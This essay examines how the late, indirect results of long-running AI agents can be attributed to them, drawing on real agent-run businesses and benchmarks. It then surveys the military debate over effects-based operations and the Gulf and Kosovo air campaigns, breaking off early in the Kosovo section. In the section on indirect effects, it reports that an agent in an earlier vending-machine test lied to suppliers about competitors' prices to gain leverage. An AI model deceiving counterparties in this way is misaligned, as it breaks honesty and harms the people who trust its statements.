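# Attributing the consequences of AI agents' long-running actions

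## Why late and indirect results are hard to trace to an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, choosing each one after seeing what the last one produced. For example, an agent can ask three suppliers for quotes, read the replies, place an order and follow up on the delivery. Some agents now work for days or months at a time, in settings where people and other systems respond to what they do. The results that matter arrive late, and by then many things besides the agent have contributed to them. Attribution means determining how far an action or agent brought about a result.

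A trajectory is the full record of one run of an agent, with its observations, its actions and the final result. The horizon is the number of steps, or the amount of time, between an action and the result used to judge it. A horizon can be long in time but short in steps. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a stock-ordering agent that gets quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. A coding agent takes far more steps but has no deliveries to wait for. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training divides credit among an AI system's actions, reports that runs averaged about 64 turns in one set-up of SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software.

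Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, measure the horizon only in steps. They distinguish this from a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model can complete at a fixed success rate. They also separate the part of the system that picks the next action from its harness, the software that runs the tools, stores the notes and retries failed steps. People usually call the two together "the agent", which becomes a problem only when something goes wrong and somebody has to find the part to fix.

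### A café and a proof

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests agents by giving them real tools and real money, opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent nicknamed Mona in charge. Human baristas make the coffee, and Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, handles almost everything else (Brooks, 2026, *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*). Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. By 11 May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales, and less than $5,000 remained of a starting budget of more than $21,000. Six months later, the café had still not made a profit. On most days it records fewer than 10 purchases, and on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in (Tuutti,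 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*).

The accounts don't show whether Mona is a bad manager. A human manager with the same budget on the same street might have lost money, or might have done very well.

The length of the run is only part of the difficulty, as a second case shows. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model spent 11 days, with limited human guidance, turning the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *FLT* (Xena, 2026), a blog post by a mathematician who had been formalizing the same theorem, describes the proof as complete. Despite the length of the run, the result is easy to judge because the checker either accepts a line or identifies the fault. The theorem also stayed the same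 while the model worked, and there were no outside changes to account for, such as a supplier raising a price.

### Four different questions

People who ask whether an agent "caused" something often confuse four questions, and answering one often doesn't help answer another. Prediction is about what an action will cause, while attribution is about what it did cause. Credit assignment divides the credit or blame for a result among earlier actions, so that training strengthens the useful ones and weakens the harmful ones. Responsibility is about who should answer for the result.

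Take Mona's stockroom. The agent ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and a supply of canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. Hardly anyone would have predicted the tomatoes. Attribution, on the other hand, is trivial, because the cans are there as a result of the agent's order. (Why it placed such orders is a further matter. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs put the ordering problems down to the limited amount of text the model can take in at once: once an old order drops out of view, the agent has no trace of it.)

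It can also be possible to predict a result without being able to trace it to particular actions. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,514.70 over five runs, with a spread of plus or minus $1,074. That is enough to make a decent forecast of the balance in a sixth run, but the average doesn't show which of the year's purchases and prices earned the money.

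Attribution and credit assignment can each succeed without the other. In December 2026 Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reported on 15 real online businesses, five for each of three models, all of which lost money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, adds that each business had $1,000 in capital. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, and sold nothing. That loss is easy to trace, since $65 of it went on advertising, but it is much less clear how a trainer should respond to it. A reward equal to profit would favour Astra's near-idleness over the conduct of Claude Fable 5.2, which made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203 per business. Few people who want an agent to run a business would want to train it to do so little.

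Training can go ahead without anyone finding out what each step did, and mostly it does. The usual signal is an outcome reward, which is based only on the final result of a trajectory. Some training methods then give every token (a word or piece of a word the model produced) an equal share of that reward. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories. In a long one, a wrong step at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it.

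It can be fairly clear who is responsible for a decision even when it is hard to know how much an agent contributed to it. Luna, another Andon Labs agent, manages a shop in San Francisco. It recommended dismissing a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Without Luna, a human manager might have acted sooner, or nobody might have counted the late arrivals. But according to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs formally employs the two full-time workers Luna hired for the shop. If the dismissed worker had the same terms, the company is the employer that has to justify the dismissal.

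Blame can be unclear even when the cause is known. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked who would be to blame if a customer of the café got food poisoning. Even if a laboratory traced the illness to one delivery that Mona had ordered, Andon Labs, the baristas, the wholesaler and the maker of the model could still dispute who was to blame.

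### Where the difficulty comes from

To say that an action caused a result is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The counterfactual contrast is the difference between the result of an action and the result a stated alternative would have had, all else equal. This difference depends on which alternative is chosen. Mona's bread order on some Tuesday may have made money compared with ordering no bread, because the baristas have to strike sandwiches from the menu when bread is missing, but lost money compared with ordering half as much. Zhang makes the same point about training: each choice of alternative action, and each assumption about what the agent does afterwards, defines a different quantity, so it is a mistake to treat "credit" as one number.

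Tracing a result to an agent means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which can only be estimated. Four things make the estimate difficult: delay, chance, other causes acting at the same time, and people or systems that react.

Delay is the most visible reason. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), a test in which an agent runs a simulated company, revenue arrives on billing cycles, research takes days to weeks, and mistakes surface later as lost customers and a damaged reputation. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 12 models a simulated startup to run for one year, starting with $200,000. Difficult clients and a growing payroll make early mistakes compound, and only three of the models consistently ended with more money than they started with. For the others, the final balance shows that the company did badly but doesn't identify which of several hundred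 turns was the expensive one. Chen and colleagues found across the literature they surveyed that a single reward or pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as the horizon grows.

Delay makes attribution harder mainly because it gives other causes time to affect the result. Delay alone would cause little difficulty. If a person plants one seed in a sealed greenhouse and a tomato appears three months later, it is easy to tell where the tomato came from.

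Some of the difference between agents' results is chance. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,181.87 ± $2,094, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,936.76 ± $1,181. The gap of about $245 is small compared with either spread. With one run each, the older model could easily have come out ahead, and even five runs are thin evidence that the newer one is better at this task. Chance matters even more in the real businesses. Gemini 4 Neon's entire revenue across five companies came from one $128 sale, so whether it earned anything depended on a single customer.

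An agent's results can also reflect causes other than its actions, which are a separate problem from chance. Much of the café's early spending went on one-time set-up costs, which are little evidence of how well Mona runs it from week to week, and Stockholm's coffee trade is competitive no matter who does the ordering. The holiday season may have affected Santa Picked Up, one of Claude Fable 5.2's businesses, which made four sales. All 15 businesses launched on 30 November and ran for the same 77 hours, so the results don't show whether it would have found four customers in March. If Andon Labs had launched a hundred more companies that week, the larger sample would have evened out luck but not the effect of the season, because every company would still have run during the holidays.

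A direct effect follows from the agent's action, such as bread arriving after the agent orders it. An indirect effect comes about through the reactions of other people or systems. Prakash's stock-ordering agent has to cope with a supplier that raises the price after the order, asks a question or never replies. In an earlier vending-machine test by Andon Labs, an agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to gain leverage. The direct effect of such a lie might be a discount. If the supplier finds out, the indirect effect might be a higher price on every later order. If the record stops at the discount, the lie will look like a success. Even the café's sales are partly a reaction. Many patrons were amused to visit a business run by an AI, and some may have come for that reason. If so, their spending is not evidence about Mona's management, and a second café under the same management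 would not get those sales.

A complex adaptive system has many parts that change their behaviour in response to one another and to what is done to them. A market is the standard example. Size matters little: even two wholesalers and a café have some of this character, while 13 million lines of Lean code lack it because their parts don't change in response to one another. In a complex adaptive system, an agent's action changes the conditions for its own later actions, so a tactic's success in May can cause it to fail in August.

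### An invented example: medicines for 40 clinics

The real cases are too messy to calculate with, so the following example is entirely invented and its facts are stipulated.

An AI agent buys medicines for 40 clinics over 26 weeks, aiming to reduce the number of days on which a clinic lacks a critical medicine. Each week the agent sees the clinics' stocks and the suppliers' prices, then places its orders. The suppliers see these orders and change their prices in response. The clinics' managers judge the agent by how many of the 7,280 clinic-days in that period were days without a critical medicine.

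Suppose that in week 4 the agent moves nearly all its orders for one antibiotic to the cheapest supplier. The direct effect is good, since the bill falls and the goods arrive. In week 10 the supplier, which now has most of the clinics' business, raises its price. A rival that lost the orders has meanwhile cut its stock. In week 13 an outbreak increases demand, and in week 15 a delivery van breaks down and three clinics run out.

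Whether the order in week 4 caused the shortage depends on what would have happened under a sensible alternative, such as an even split between the two suppliers that week, with the same outbreak and the same broken van. The rival might then have kept enough stock to cover the gap, or the outbreak might have emptied both warehouses anyway. The trajectory contains the order, the price rise and the shortage, but not the rival's reason for cutting its stock or the amount it would otherwise have held.

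The four questions also arise at different times. The time for prediction is week 4, when the agent or a supervisor could have asked how a concentrated order would affect prices. In week 15, the clinics' managers owe their patients an answer, even if nobody has worked out the cause yet. Attribution can begin then, but some of the price effects haven't happened yet. Training on the outcome has to wait until week 26, when the shortage is recorded as a few clinic-days in a total that also reflects every other order.

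Armed forces have long argued about a similar problem in effects-based operations, military planning that starts from the desired effects on an opponent and works back to the actions meant to cause them. Critics objected that a campaign against an enemy who reacts is too complex to predict in that way. A planner who expects a strike to produce a surrender three months later faces the same delay, chance, rival causes and reactions as the clinics' agent. The main difference is that developers can often copy an agent and run it again, while nobody can rerun a war. How much this helps depends on how much of the agent's environment they can also copy. Andon Labs could give each model five attempts at the vending-machine business because the whole business was simulated, whereas a second run of the clinics' agent would deal with suppliers who had already experienced the first.

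## The military dispute over effects-based operations

In effects-based operations (EBO), a staff plans backwards from the effects it wants. The approach grew out of the US Air Force's planning for the 1991 Gulf War and spread through the American armed forces over the next fifteen years. In August 2008 General James Mattis, the Marine who led US Joint Forces Command, ordered his staff to stop using the term. The order mattered outside the command because the command developed concepts and training for all the services.

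By then the two sides often meant different things by "effects-based operations", and some of the loudest objections were to a version that the idea's main developer disowned.

### Planning backwards from an effect

*Thinking Effects* (Mann, Endersby and Searle, 2002), a study for the Air Force's university, sets out the steps a planner follows. The planner first states the objective, which should come from a political aim, and then names the effects, meaning the conditions that would achieve the objective. If the objective is to know more about a battle than the enemy does, one effect that would help is for enemy commanders to lose control of their troops.

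The planner then looks for nodes, the points in the enemy's systems that other parts depend on, and for an action at one of them that would cause the effect. The planner must also explain why the action should work, an explanation Mann and colleagues call the causal linkage. Bombing a headquarters would weaken the commanders' control by killing them or cutting their communications. Breaking into their network and sending false orders would weaken it by misleading the troops. Both actions serve the same effect, but they conflict, because a ruined headquarters can't pass on false orders.

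American planners used to go straight from objectives to tasks, largely by looking at what had worked before. Destroying transport hubs had helped defeat the German army in the Second World War, so they tended to think it would help against any army. If planners state the causal linkage between a task and its objective, they can check whether it holds for the army they face. Losing a railway junction won't do much harm to an army that needs few supplies or gets them by another route.

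Before acting, the planner also has to ask what else the action will cause, and can never conclude that it will cause nothing else. Electricity grids often cross borders, so an attack on one country's supply can black out a neutral neighbour. In 1991 the planners who cut Baghdad's power failed to foresee that water-treatment plants and hospitals would close.

After the action, the staff checks whether the effects have appeared and are achieving the objective, and changes the plan if not. Mann and colleagues would sometimes rather act on a plan that is 40 or 50 per cent right, and correct it quickly, than wait for one that is 80 per cent right. They also suggest that looking for signs of failure may be more useful than looking for signs of success. If signs of success don't appear, the staff can't tell whether the plan is failing or the effect needs more time, but if signs of failure accumulate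 quickly, the staff has reason to change the plan at once.

### Three things called EBO

In 1990 Colonel John Warden headed Checkmate, an Air Force planning cell in the Pentagon. He thought of an enemy as a system held together by a few vital "centres of gravity", which an air force should attack first. He pictured it as concentric rings with the leadership in the middle, and aimed to paralyse a country from the inside out. David Deptula, then a lieutenant colonel, joined the cell at the start of the crisis over Kuwait and became the main planner of the coalition's air attacks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* (2013), his first attack plan had a column headed "effects". The coalition then attacked every kind of target at the same time instead of working through a list. It attacked about 150 sets of targets on the first day.

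In *Chaos versus Predictability*, a 2004 article in the Australian Army's journal, Kelly and Kilcullen saw little new in this. Soviet theorists of the 1920s and 1930s had already proposed making an army collapse by knocking out the nodes that carry its orders and reports.

Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine, was the most persistent opponent of EBO, but he approved of the Gulf War version. In Joint Force Quarterly's *Focus on Land Warfare* (2009), he divided EBO into three varieties, beginning with Warden and Deptula's way of choosing targets. Manuals at the time gave only the damage a particular weapon would do to a particular type of target. Warden and Deptula wanted targeting officers to think about whole systems and ask, for example, how to knock out an anti-aircraft missile battery without destroying every launcher, or how to weaken a power grid without putting it out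 of action for years. Van Riper thought this was sensible planning, though he saw no need for the word "effects" when "purpose" or "intent" would do.

Van Riper's second variety was mostly a change of name. The US Army renamed its fire support coordination centres "effects coordination cells" to remind officers that they could also use deception, electronic warfare and psychological operations. In 2007 it went back to the old name.

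Concept developers at Joint Forces Command began work in late 2000 on the variety he called the most egregious. They divided an enemy country into political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information systems. System-of-systems analysis would map the nodes in each system and the links within and between the systems. A second procedure, operational net assessment, would use the map to identify which nodes to act on, by diplomatic, informational, military or economic means, and what effects would follow in the other systems. Such a map might link closing a port to lost revenue, then to discontent among officials, and then to pressure on the government.

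The command made large claims for this. Its 2003 primer, which Van Riper quotes, described forcing an enemy to "choose only options that we make available". Another of the command's documents, the Joint Warfighting Center's *JWFC Doctrine Pam 4* (2004), more modestly describes operational net assessment as a process and a set of products that would significantly improve effects-based planning. In *Campaign Phasing and the New Joint Publication 5-0*, Vego (2006) complained that the latest draft of the planning manual for all the services tried to combine system-of-systems analysis with traditional planning, and so made the idea of a centre of gravity useless.

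Van Riper's main objection was that the command had taken a method suited to structurally complex systems and applied it to interactively complex ones. A structurally complex system, such as an air-defence network or a railway, can have thousands of parts, but the links between them stay mostly fixed. A planner can find the nodes, and losing one has much the same result from one day to the next. In an interactively complex system, such as an economy or a social group, the relationships keep changing and are often hidden, and the system can recover after losing a part, so looking for nodes to destroy is usually a waste of time.

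Other writers make nearly the same distinction, between closed and open systems. In *Effects-Based Operations*, a study for the research institute RAND, Davis (2001) calls a system closed if it can't effectively draw on outside resources to change. In the invented example of the 40 clinics, the road network is structurally complex and the market for medicines is interactively complex.

The distinction between closed and open systems isn't always clear. A power grid is less closed if its engineers can import electricity, and the people who depend on it can react in many ways. Planners can often predict that a strike will turn off the lights in a city, but what the inhabitants will then think of their government depends on an open system, even though the target was a closed one.

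### The case against EBO

Kelly and Kilcullen accept that nearly all military operations aim at effects of some kind. But they doubt that anyone can reliably predict how a political community will respond to a stimulus, or that a government could produce an analysis good enough to choose the stimulus.

The critics doubt prediction because they see war as the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz did, as a clash of wills in which hatred, fear, chance and cold calculation act on one another. In their view, this makes war a complex adaptive system. They describe effects-based operations as a way of sending an enemy messages. A message has the intended effect only if the enemy reads it as the sender meant it and then weighs the consequences as the sender expects. Early in their 1993 mission in Somalia, American forces meant to show restraint, but the clan led by Mohammed Farah Aideed took it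 for weakness. A movement that uses suicide bombers may keep fighting after losses that would stop a government.

Each action also affects people other than the enemy. A guerrilla hiding in a cave is somebody's husband or cousin. To work out the effects of killing him, a planner would need to know who everyone in the cave is and how each of their relatives would respond.

The doubt about analysis concerns the side sending the messages. Democracies debate the use of force in public, so an enemy hears the doubts along with the threats. Kelly and Kilcullen point out that assembling a whole-of-nation response is enormously difficult even for a problem like salt in farmland. Although they don't reject the aim of fighting with less bloodshed, they expect EBO to remain "at best a worthy aspiration". They recommend that armies learn to use force with more discrimination.

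Mattis made a similar argument about prediction in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* and added a complaint about organization. He listed nine faults that the Army, the Marine Corps and other observers had found. They said EBO assumes an unachievable level of predictability, can't correctly anticipate how leaders and societies will react, requires unattainable knowledge of the enemy, and leaves out passion, imagination and willpower. They also said it is over-engineered, pulls decisions up to headquarters, puts the staff in charge instead of the commander, fails to give subordinates clear and timely direction, and uses confusing words. Mattis also cited assessments that partly blamed EBO for Israel's poor performance in Lebanon in 2006.

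The two critiques are less independent than they look. Mattis attributes to Clausewitz the statement that chance, uncertainty and friction make even the first consequences of military action "highly conjectural", but the wording is Kelly and Kilcullen's, and Mattis's footnote points to their article.

Mattis argues that trying to predict the enemy also causes organizational problems, because it creates what he calls an "information appetite". A staff that believes it could predict the enemy with enough information will keep asking for more, so the headquarters grows and the troops wait for orders. He wanted a force that could act under uncertainty instead of trying to remove it first.

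The order was only a partial ban. Mattis kept the analysis of nodes for choosing targets, periodic assessments of progress, and the study of a society's history, culture and politics. He agreed that effects-based thinking can help against well-defined closed systems such as power grids, road networks and railways. He also credited EBO with making officers examine the results they wanted and with improving assessment, which had previously stopped at counting the damage.

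Mattis replaced the rest with mission-type orders, an older practice in which a commander gives subordinates a task and the reason for it, and leaves the method to them. Van Riper gives the example of an order to seize a bridge to stop the enemy from moving south. An officer who knows the reason will also watch for a nearby ford or barges, which he might ignore if told only to seize the bridge. Mattis also added constant feedback, the design of whole campaigns, and clear statements of ends, ways and means.

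### The replies

Two Air Force colonels, Mason Carpenter and William Andrews, answered Mattis in the same issue of the journal as Van Riper's article. They agreed that Joint Forces Command had promised a predictability that nobody could deliver. They blamed the "highly deterministic" computer modelling that the command had bundled with EBO over the services' objections. They proposed separating EBO from operational net assessment and system-of-systems analysis, and judging each on its merits.

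Carpenter and Andrews's strongest evidence is the Air Force's own doctrine of April 2007, whose principles of EBO describe war as a clash of complex adaptive systems. According to these principles, planners should always try to account for how the enemy will respond, cause and effect are often hard to trace, and comprehensive knowledge is important but takes resources to acquire. This is hard to reconcile with the accusation that the Air Force treated an enemy as a machine. The doctrine is better evidence against Mattis, who wrote in 2008, than against Kelly and Kilcullen, whose article came out in 2004.

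The colonels also denied that EBO causes centralization. They argued that senior commanders in every service praise decentralized decision-making but still decide things themselves, because modern communications make it possible and because they fear the political consequences of a mistake at the front. In their view, a commander who explains which effect he wants has already given his subordinates most of a mission-type order.

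Deptula, by then a lieutenant general, had replied to such charges two years before Mattis's order. In his foreword to the spring 2006 issue of Air & Space Power Journal, he called EBO "a methodology or a way of thinking", not a framework, system or organization. He wrote that it did not require complete knowledge of an adversary's intentions, ignore the human side of war or depend on centralization. He later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Joint Forces Command had turned the idea into a checklist of dozens of steps, which he said ran counter to its essence.

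Other contributors to the Air & Space Power Journal issue made this way of thinking more specific. J. P. Hunerwadel, a retired officer at the Air Force's doctrine centre, wrote that small inputs in war can produce very large outputs, and that the same input never produces exactly the same output twice. He concluded that planning, action and assessment have to form a single adaptive whole, in which a staff keeps asking whether it is doing the right things and whether it is doing them correctly. He also wanted commanders to assign tasks by mission-type orders. Mattis would have had little reason to oppose these ideas as written.

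The added software is only partly to blame. *Thinking Effects* includes neither of Joint Forces Command's two procedures, but its approach requires a great deal of knowledge. Mann and colleagues want researchers to establish, before any crisis, how each foreign group thinks, what it values, who makes its decisions and what it would fight for. They note that analysts can already determine very accurately what an attack will do to a physical system, and say the next step is similar sophistication about psychological effects. They admit that the research can never be complete, but they still hope to extend to people an analysis that had worked on power grids. Van Riper objected to that step.

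Deptula expresses a similar hope in his foreword. After denying that EBO needs complete knowledge, he asks the reader to imagine a future commander who anticipates an enemy's actions and options well in advance. He even thinks it realistic that a country might one day impose its will on an adversary without the adversary noticing.

Defenders of EBO have to choose between a narrow and a broad definition. If EBO is only the habit of asking what an action is for and what else it might cause, the arguments about prediction mostly do not apply to it. But then it is hard to distinguish from good planning, which was Kelly and Kilcullen's complaint about the Australian definition. If EBO also includes the ability to anticipate how people will behave, it is distinctive, but those arguments apply in full. Its defenders tended to use the narrow definition when answering critics and the broad one when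 discussing the future.

### Putting odds on effects

Paul Davis had taken a middle position in 2001, before most of this happened. Like the Air Force, he disliked planning that counts only destroyed tanks, and he saw the enemy as a system. But he made probability part of his definition of EBO, under which planners should consider the full range of direct, indirect and cascading effects, each of which an action may achieve "with different degrees of probability".

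A staff should give a commander three forecasts: the most likely result, a best case and a worst case. The best and worst cases are roughly 90 per cent limits, meaning the staff thinks there is about a one in ten chance of a result worse than the worst case. Davis uses a hypothetical decision to show the difference this makes. Aircraft and missiles are trying to stop an invading army, and the commander has to decide whether to place a small ground force in its path. The staff expects the army to halt after 90 kilometres, with a best case of 50 and a worst case of 120.

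| Where the ground force would stand | Most likely halt | Worst-case halt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 90 km | 120 km | Don't send it, unless political leaders insist |
| 150 km | 90 km | 120 km | Send it, if its presence is valuable enough |

A planner who looked only at the most likely result would place the force at 100 kilometres, since the invaders should stop 10 kilometres short of it. Davis's commander rejects that position because the invaders would overrun it in the worst case. Knowing how wrong the forecast might be lets the commander choose a position that allows for the error, even though the forecast itself is no more accurate.

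Davis does not expect the odds to be good. He lists intelligence failures from Pearl Harbor to the fall of the Shah of Iran, and notes that individuals behave inconsistently even in seemingly identical circumstances. Since much of the uncertainty will remain after the best analysis, he wants staffs to plan for adaptation by watching events as they happen and preparing to change the operation. He also considers the choice between wearing an enemy down and seeking effects a false one, because destroying forces and taking ground are sometimes the way to change a leader's mind.

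The probabilities are the weak point. Davis says that staffs will have to judge them subjectively, and people who are wrong about the most likely case are often wrong about the worst case too. He says there was virtual consensus before the bombing of Serbia in 1999 that President Milosevic would give in immediately. A staff asked then for a worst case might well have named one that was far too mild. Stating the odds at least makes it possible to detect overconfidence, because an overconfident staff's worst cases will repeatedly turn out too mild. But this takes many forecasts, and countries fight too few wars to provide them quickly.

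### What the arguments count against

Four of the nine faults Mattis finds in EBO are about prediction: the predictability it assumes, the reactions of complex systems, knowledge of the enemy, and the human side of war. The other five are about how a headquarters works, and none of the nine is about finding out afterwards what happened.

The complaints about organization are the easiest to answer, since a better-run headquarters could drop the jargon and the checklists and still plan from effects. Van Riper pointed out that the examples of effects in the new manuals were just tasks in the past tense, so that the task "defeat Red's attack" became the effect "defeated Red's attack". He estimated that the military had spent tens of millions of dollars to reach this result. This is a fair criticism of the manuals, but it doesn't apply to Warden and Deptula's method. The complaint about centralization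 is harder to answer, at least for Joint Forces Command's version. A map of six national systems needs a large staff to draw and update it, and decisions will tend to be made where that staff works.

The arguments about prediction are stronger, though some of them would also rule out planning that works. Van Riper points out that there are about 10¹²⁸ possible games of chess and only 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe, and asks how anyone could then trace an action through an economy. But a planner can choose well without listing every outcome, just as chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s without tracing every game. The stronger part of the comparison is that chess has fixed rules that both players know, whereas nobody knows the rules of an economy or a clan. Mattis was right to keep target analysis, but he should have given it up if even the first consequences of every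 military action were highly conjectural.

A narrower claim survives, that planners can't reliably predict how people will respond when the plan depends on a particular response. This is enough to refute operational net assessment as its developers described it. It is a weaker objection to Davis, who expects forecasts to fail and plans for that. It also applies partly to Mattis, since an order to seize a bridge so that the enemy can't move south rests on a prediction too. But the chain of causes is shorter, and an officer who sees it break can act without waiting for a headquarters to revise the plan.

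Assessment got less attention than it deserved. The best argument against it comes from Davis, who generally supported EBO. He writes that the idea of cause and effect begins to break down in a complex adaptive system, because so many things besides the action contribute to a result. Milosevic eventually gave in, for example, but Davis doubts that anyone will ever know precisely why. Kelly and Kilcullen raise a related problem when they ask what criteria an army could use to judge how each group in an Iraqi city perceives the army's actions.

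A commander can find that a condition has changed without knowing whether his own action changed it. Aerial photographs can show that a grid is down, and a staff usually knows who bombed it. They can also show that an army has left a town, but not whether it left because of the bombing, a shortage of food or an order from its capital. Periodic assessments like those Mattis kept can measure progress without identifying its cause, but a commander who doesn't know the cause doesn't know which actions to repeat. Mattis relied less on forecasts than the advocates of EBO did, so he had to rely more on feedback, and any doubt about assessment weakens his remedy at least as much as it weakens EBO.

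### The idea after 2008

Mattis couldn't direct the doctrine of all the services, but the Joint Staff quietly supported him, saying that most of EBO had never entered joint doctrine. Its vocabulary had entered, however. Carpenter and Andrews found no uses of "effects" in the 1995 edition of the joint planning manual, three in the 2002 edition and 124 in the edition then in force.

Rivalry between the services played some part in the dispute. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, argues that advocates of ground power saw EBO as a threat to their budgets, and notes that Mattis had opposed it before he took over the command. That may explain his zeal in issuing the order, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can predict how a society will react to bombing.

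Joint Forces Command closed in 2011. By December 2013, Air & Space Forces Magazine was describing EBO as purged first from the joint vocabulary and then from joint doctrine. The milder version, an "effects-based approach to operations", lasted longer. In 2013 the Air Force was preparing a manual that endorsed it as a way of thinking that required no particular strategy. A passage of the joint operations manual reproduced in Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* also uses the phrase "effects-based approach", and treats desired effects simply as the conditions a force must establish to reach its objectives.

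In January 2025 the Air Force issued new manuals on operations, command and control, and planning. Erwin's *Air Force doctrine realigns to create a more lethal, resilient force* presents them as part of the service's preparation for competition between great powers. The Air Force's basic doctrine, *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1, The Air Force*, now puts mission command first among its tenets of airpower. Under mission command, subordinates decide how to carry out a commander's intent, much as Mattis had wanted.

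## What campaigns showed about planned and actual effects

Both sides of the dispute cited experience, often from the same wars. In Joint Force Quarterly, Carpenter and Andrews called effects-based operations "combat proven" and credited them with the success of the air campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and over Kosovo in 1999. Mattis had cited the same two campaigns as evidence that precision bombing is ineffective by itself. Carpenter and Andrews replied that no country uses one instrument of power in isolation, so judging any of them "alone" is pointless. This is a fair reply, but it also undermines their own claim, because they can't credit the victories to a method of planning the bombing if nobody can separate the bombing from everything that went with it.

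### Iraq, 1991

After the Gulf War, the US Air Force commissioned the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a detailed study of the air campaign. Davis adapted one of its tables, which compares the effects the planners wanted with the results.

| Target | Planned effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Shut down the national grid with little lasting damage | Grid shut down quickly, with some unintended damage |
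| Oil | Cut off the army's fuel and lubricants, again without lasting damage | Refining down 94%, but only 20% of fuels and lubricants destroyed |
| Railways and bridges | Cut the supply lines to the army in and around Kuwait | All bridges destroyed, but the Iraqis found ways round and the effects were short-lived |
| Leadership and communications | Disrupt the government and isolate Saddam Hussein from his people and troops | Disruption unknown; Saddam still in charge; telecommunications much reduced but not cut |
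| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and Scud missiles | Destroy the weapons and the means of making them; prevent their use | Only some chemical weapons destroyed, but their use deterred; nuclear programme merely "inconvenienced"; missile launches somewhat reduced |
| Ground forces | Destroy the Republican Guard; halve the army's effectiveness before the ground attack | Guard hurt much less than intended, though arguably immobilised; front-line units lost half their strength or most of their morale |

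Bombing oil facilities, bridges and telephone systems did much of the intended physical damage but didn't produce the intended result. Refineries matter little in a six-week war if the army can live off its stores, and Davis notes that Iraq had stocked so many supplies near the front that attacks on its logistics were relatively ineffective. The coalition also hit government buildings, but it never found out how much worse the government worked afterwards.

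It is tempting to conclude that bombing can break things but can't change what people do. The other rows don't fit that conclusion. The planners got the function they wanted from the attack on the grid, which stopped working, and it was the physical side that went wrong, because the bombs did more damage than they had intended. Iraq's weapons come close to the opposite case. Most of the physical effects failed, partly because the coalition didn't discover the extent of the weapons programmes until after the war, yet Iraq used no chemical weapons. (The word "deterred" is itself a causal claim. Iraq may have held back because of the bombing, because it feared retaliation, or for some reason of its own.)

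The largest exceptions are the Iraqi soldiers and airmen. Many front-line units waited to surrender, and the air force didn't fight the coalition's aircraft and eventually fled to Iran. These changes in behaviour each helped the coalition at least as much as the broken bridges did. The planners had trouble even defining what they wanted from the Iraqi ground forces. Davis's version of the table has a question mark after the suggestion that halving the army's effectiveness meant destroying half its armoured vehicles. Vehicle losses don't determine effectiveness, because a division can fight on after losing half its tanks or give up after losing very few.

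The behaviour of many people under similar pressure is easier to predict than the decision of one ruler. After weeks of bombing, a large share of a conscript army will probably stop fighting, and a commander can plan on that without knowing which units it will be. Planners could not rely on an average in this way to predict what Saddam would do. Davis counts the expectation, when the war ended, that Iraqis would soon overthrow him among the major intelligence failures.

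One strike changed the coalition's own behaviour. In mid-February American aircraft bombed the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which planners took for an ordinary command post. The strike killed civilians sheltering inside, and Iraq showed the bodies to international television crews. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander, then began personally reviewing targets in central Baghdad, and the coalition put less pressure on some leadership targets for the rest of the war. The strike destroyed the bunker as planned, but indirectly weakened the campaign against the government.

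The table also can't show which attacks made the front-line units give up, because the bombs, hunger, fear of the coming ground attack and reluctance to die for Kuwait all affected the same men in the same weeks. Davis remarks that American resources were so massive that the coalition attacked virtually every kind of target, so it didn't have to settle which kind mattered most. Attacking everything is a good way to win a war, but it makes it hard to learn afterward which attacks mattered. *The Semifinal Verdict* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1992) reports that Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, attributed the decisiveness of the victory "in large measure" to airpower. He may well have been right about airpower as a whole, but a planner choosing between bridges and refineries needs to know how much attacking each kind of target contributed.

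### Kosovo, 1999

In early 1999 NATO wanted Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, to sign the Rambouillet Agreement, which would have ended Serb control of the province of Kosovo and brought in a NATO-led peacekeeping force. He refused, and NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March. Many allied leaders expected him to give in within days. He accepted NATO's terms on 3 June, and the bombing stopped a week later, after 78 days.

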